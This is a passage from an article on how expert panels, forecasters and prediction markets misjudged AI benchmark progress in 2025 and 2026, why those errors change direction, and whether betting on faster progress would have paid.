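Other forecasters also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel from 20 April to 11 May about the same measure at 80% success, when the record was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, close to the experts' median forecast for the end of December. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier survey of the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive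 programming. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra) | 174 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | About 80% (Cotra) | 87% |
| Software task at 50% success | 24 hours (Cotra) | About 12 hours by February |
| Software task at 80% success | 3.4 hours (expert panel) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
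| LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% (expert panel) | 33% |

Claude Fable 5 achieved the FrontierMath result, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). The model scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% at the start of the year.

One trend forecast was too slow by years. Researchers had measured the length of problem that models could solve half the time without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they thought this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model solved nearly all the test tasks, which makes the estimate uncertain, and anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible.

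Cotra had also made forecasts about ten practical tasks, giving five about an 80% chance and five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded them in August, with help from two AI models. Of the five likelier tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the Olympiad's hardest problem, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It seemed close to making a four-minute film, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the five less likely tasks, AI had arguably managed only one, the mathematics for a paper in a top journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper well enough.

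Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. But if AI had completed four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December, the probabilities would have been exactly right. Yes-or-no forecasts for the end of a year can be well calibrated even when the forecaster expected the events to happen several months later than they did.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, a development expected in 12 months would take about 18. The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

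By summer 2026, progress had come closer to the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90% of that pace, after dropping some old predictions from the comparison. These estimates depend on how AI Futures Project weights each measure, and it was evaluating its own predictions. Still, AI moved faster than Cotra and the expert panel expected in 2026 and slower than the scenario predicted.

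### Why the errors change direction

One explanation for slow forecasts is that people judge a task by how hard it would be for a person. An Olympiad gold medal takes a talented student years of work, so it seems a long way off for a machine too. Some respondents to the 2025 survey reasoned this way about Cybench, writing that the tasks were very hard without working out what the recent trend implied. The median forecast was 20 points too low. Others forecast low scores because they expected companies to hide good results so as not to seem dangerous.

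Cotra's list is a better test, because how hard the tasks are for people was a poor guide to the order of AI progress. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of organising a birthday party, which most adults can do, and a 20% chance of proving a theorem worthy of a top journal, which very few can. By August, AI had come closer to proving the theorem. A computer can check a proof at once, but organising a party involves dozens of messages, a budget and guests who don't reply. Forecasters who rank tasks by how hard they are for people will probably predict that AI will master mathematics later than it does and errands sooner than it does.

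Crowds seem to forecast better once a score has started to rise. In romeodean's (2024) question, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark*, 25 forecasters had a community estimate of 30.9% for the end of 2024, and the result was 29.38%. But they could update their forecasts until the last day, so this may show only that they kept up with the news. The expert panel in spring 2026 also had a recent record to work from, but the score doubled before the survey closed.

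People can also expect too much when a score is rising. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed as scores approached the maximum, perhaps because the last problems were the hardest and between 5% and 10% of them may have been faulty. Anyone who extended the steep middle part of the curve would have expected a score above 90%. Extending a trend therefore works best when a score is well above zero and well below the maximum, and even then only if companies keep making progress in the same way.

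Both approaches fail when methods change suddenly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. The first reasoning models scored about 137. From there, the record would have reached about 150 by November 2026 at 6 points a year, or about 167 at 14. The actual record was 174, so even someone who had spotted the new trend immediately would have forecast too low a score.

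Forecasters can also react too strongly to such a change, as they did after o3's jump on FrontierMath. They were impressed by OpenAI's own measurement of 24%, but Epoch AI's best score for o3 was only about 19%. A single result can't show whether progress has sped up permanently or jumped once and will continue at the old rate.

The tournament's participants also forecast up to three years ahead, while the survey's respondents forecast one year ahead and already knew about reasoning models, at least in outline. The survey's better results may therefore be weak evidence that forecasters had learned from 2022.

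### Would betting on faster progress have paid?

After AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025, some traders proposed finding difficult benchmarks on which AI already scores above 10% and betting on faster progress than the market expects. This strategy depends on prices being too low, which is a stronger claim than that progress is fast. The table shows what four such bets would have earned at prices quoted earlier, for contracts that pay 100 if the answer is Yes.

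| Bet | Price of Yes | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025, shortly before the contest | 45 | +55 |
| FrontierMath at 50% or more by the end of 2025, in February | 59 | −59 |
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% or more by the end of 2025, in February | 58 | −58 |
| Arena score of 1500 before January 2026, in December | 12 | −12 |

A trader who bought one of each would have spent 174 and got back 100. Four bets are far too few to reject the strategy, and a list from 2026 would probably look better. But they show that AI can make remarkable progress in a year when betting on it loses money. The IQ question is similar, since the late-2025 forecast put a score above 130 on an unpublished test 3½ months too early.

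People who expect faster progress don't seem to forecast better, either. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), three of its staff finished in the top 41 of 413, but each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025 and then underestimated software progress for 2026, so a trader who corrected for the first error by lowering the 2026 forecast would have made the second error larger.

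Traders can also predict AI progress correctly but misjudge a market because of its rules. One trader followed the strategy on ARC-AGI-2, where AI scores were rising quickly, and later realised that the market was about a prize. To win the prize, a team had to publish its system and run it on about $50 worth of computing, so the leading companies' best models didn't count, however well they scored.

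The strategy also stops working once enough traders have noticed the same thing. In March 2026, prices on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months, compared with a little over six months on the long-run trend. At the faster rate, the length of software task AI could complete would grow from under five hours to about 40 in a year. One trader complained that people merely assumed recent doubling times would continue, when the times were obviously getting shorter. But prices already reflected the recent acceleration, so a bet on a doubling time below three months would have won only if AI progress sped up again.
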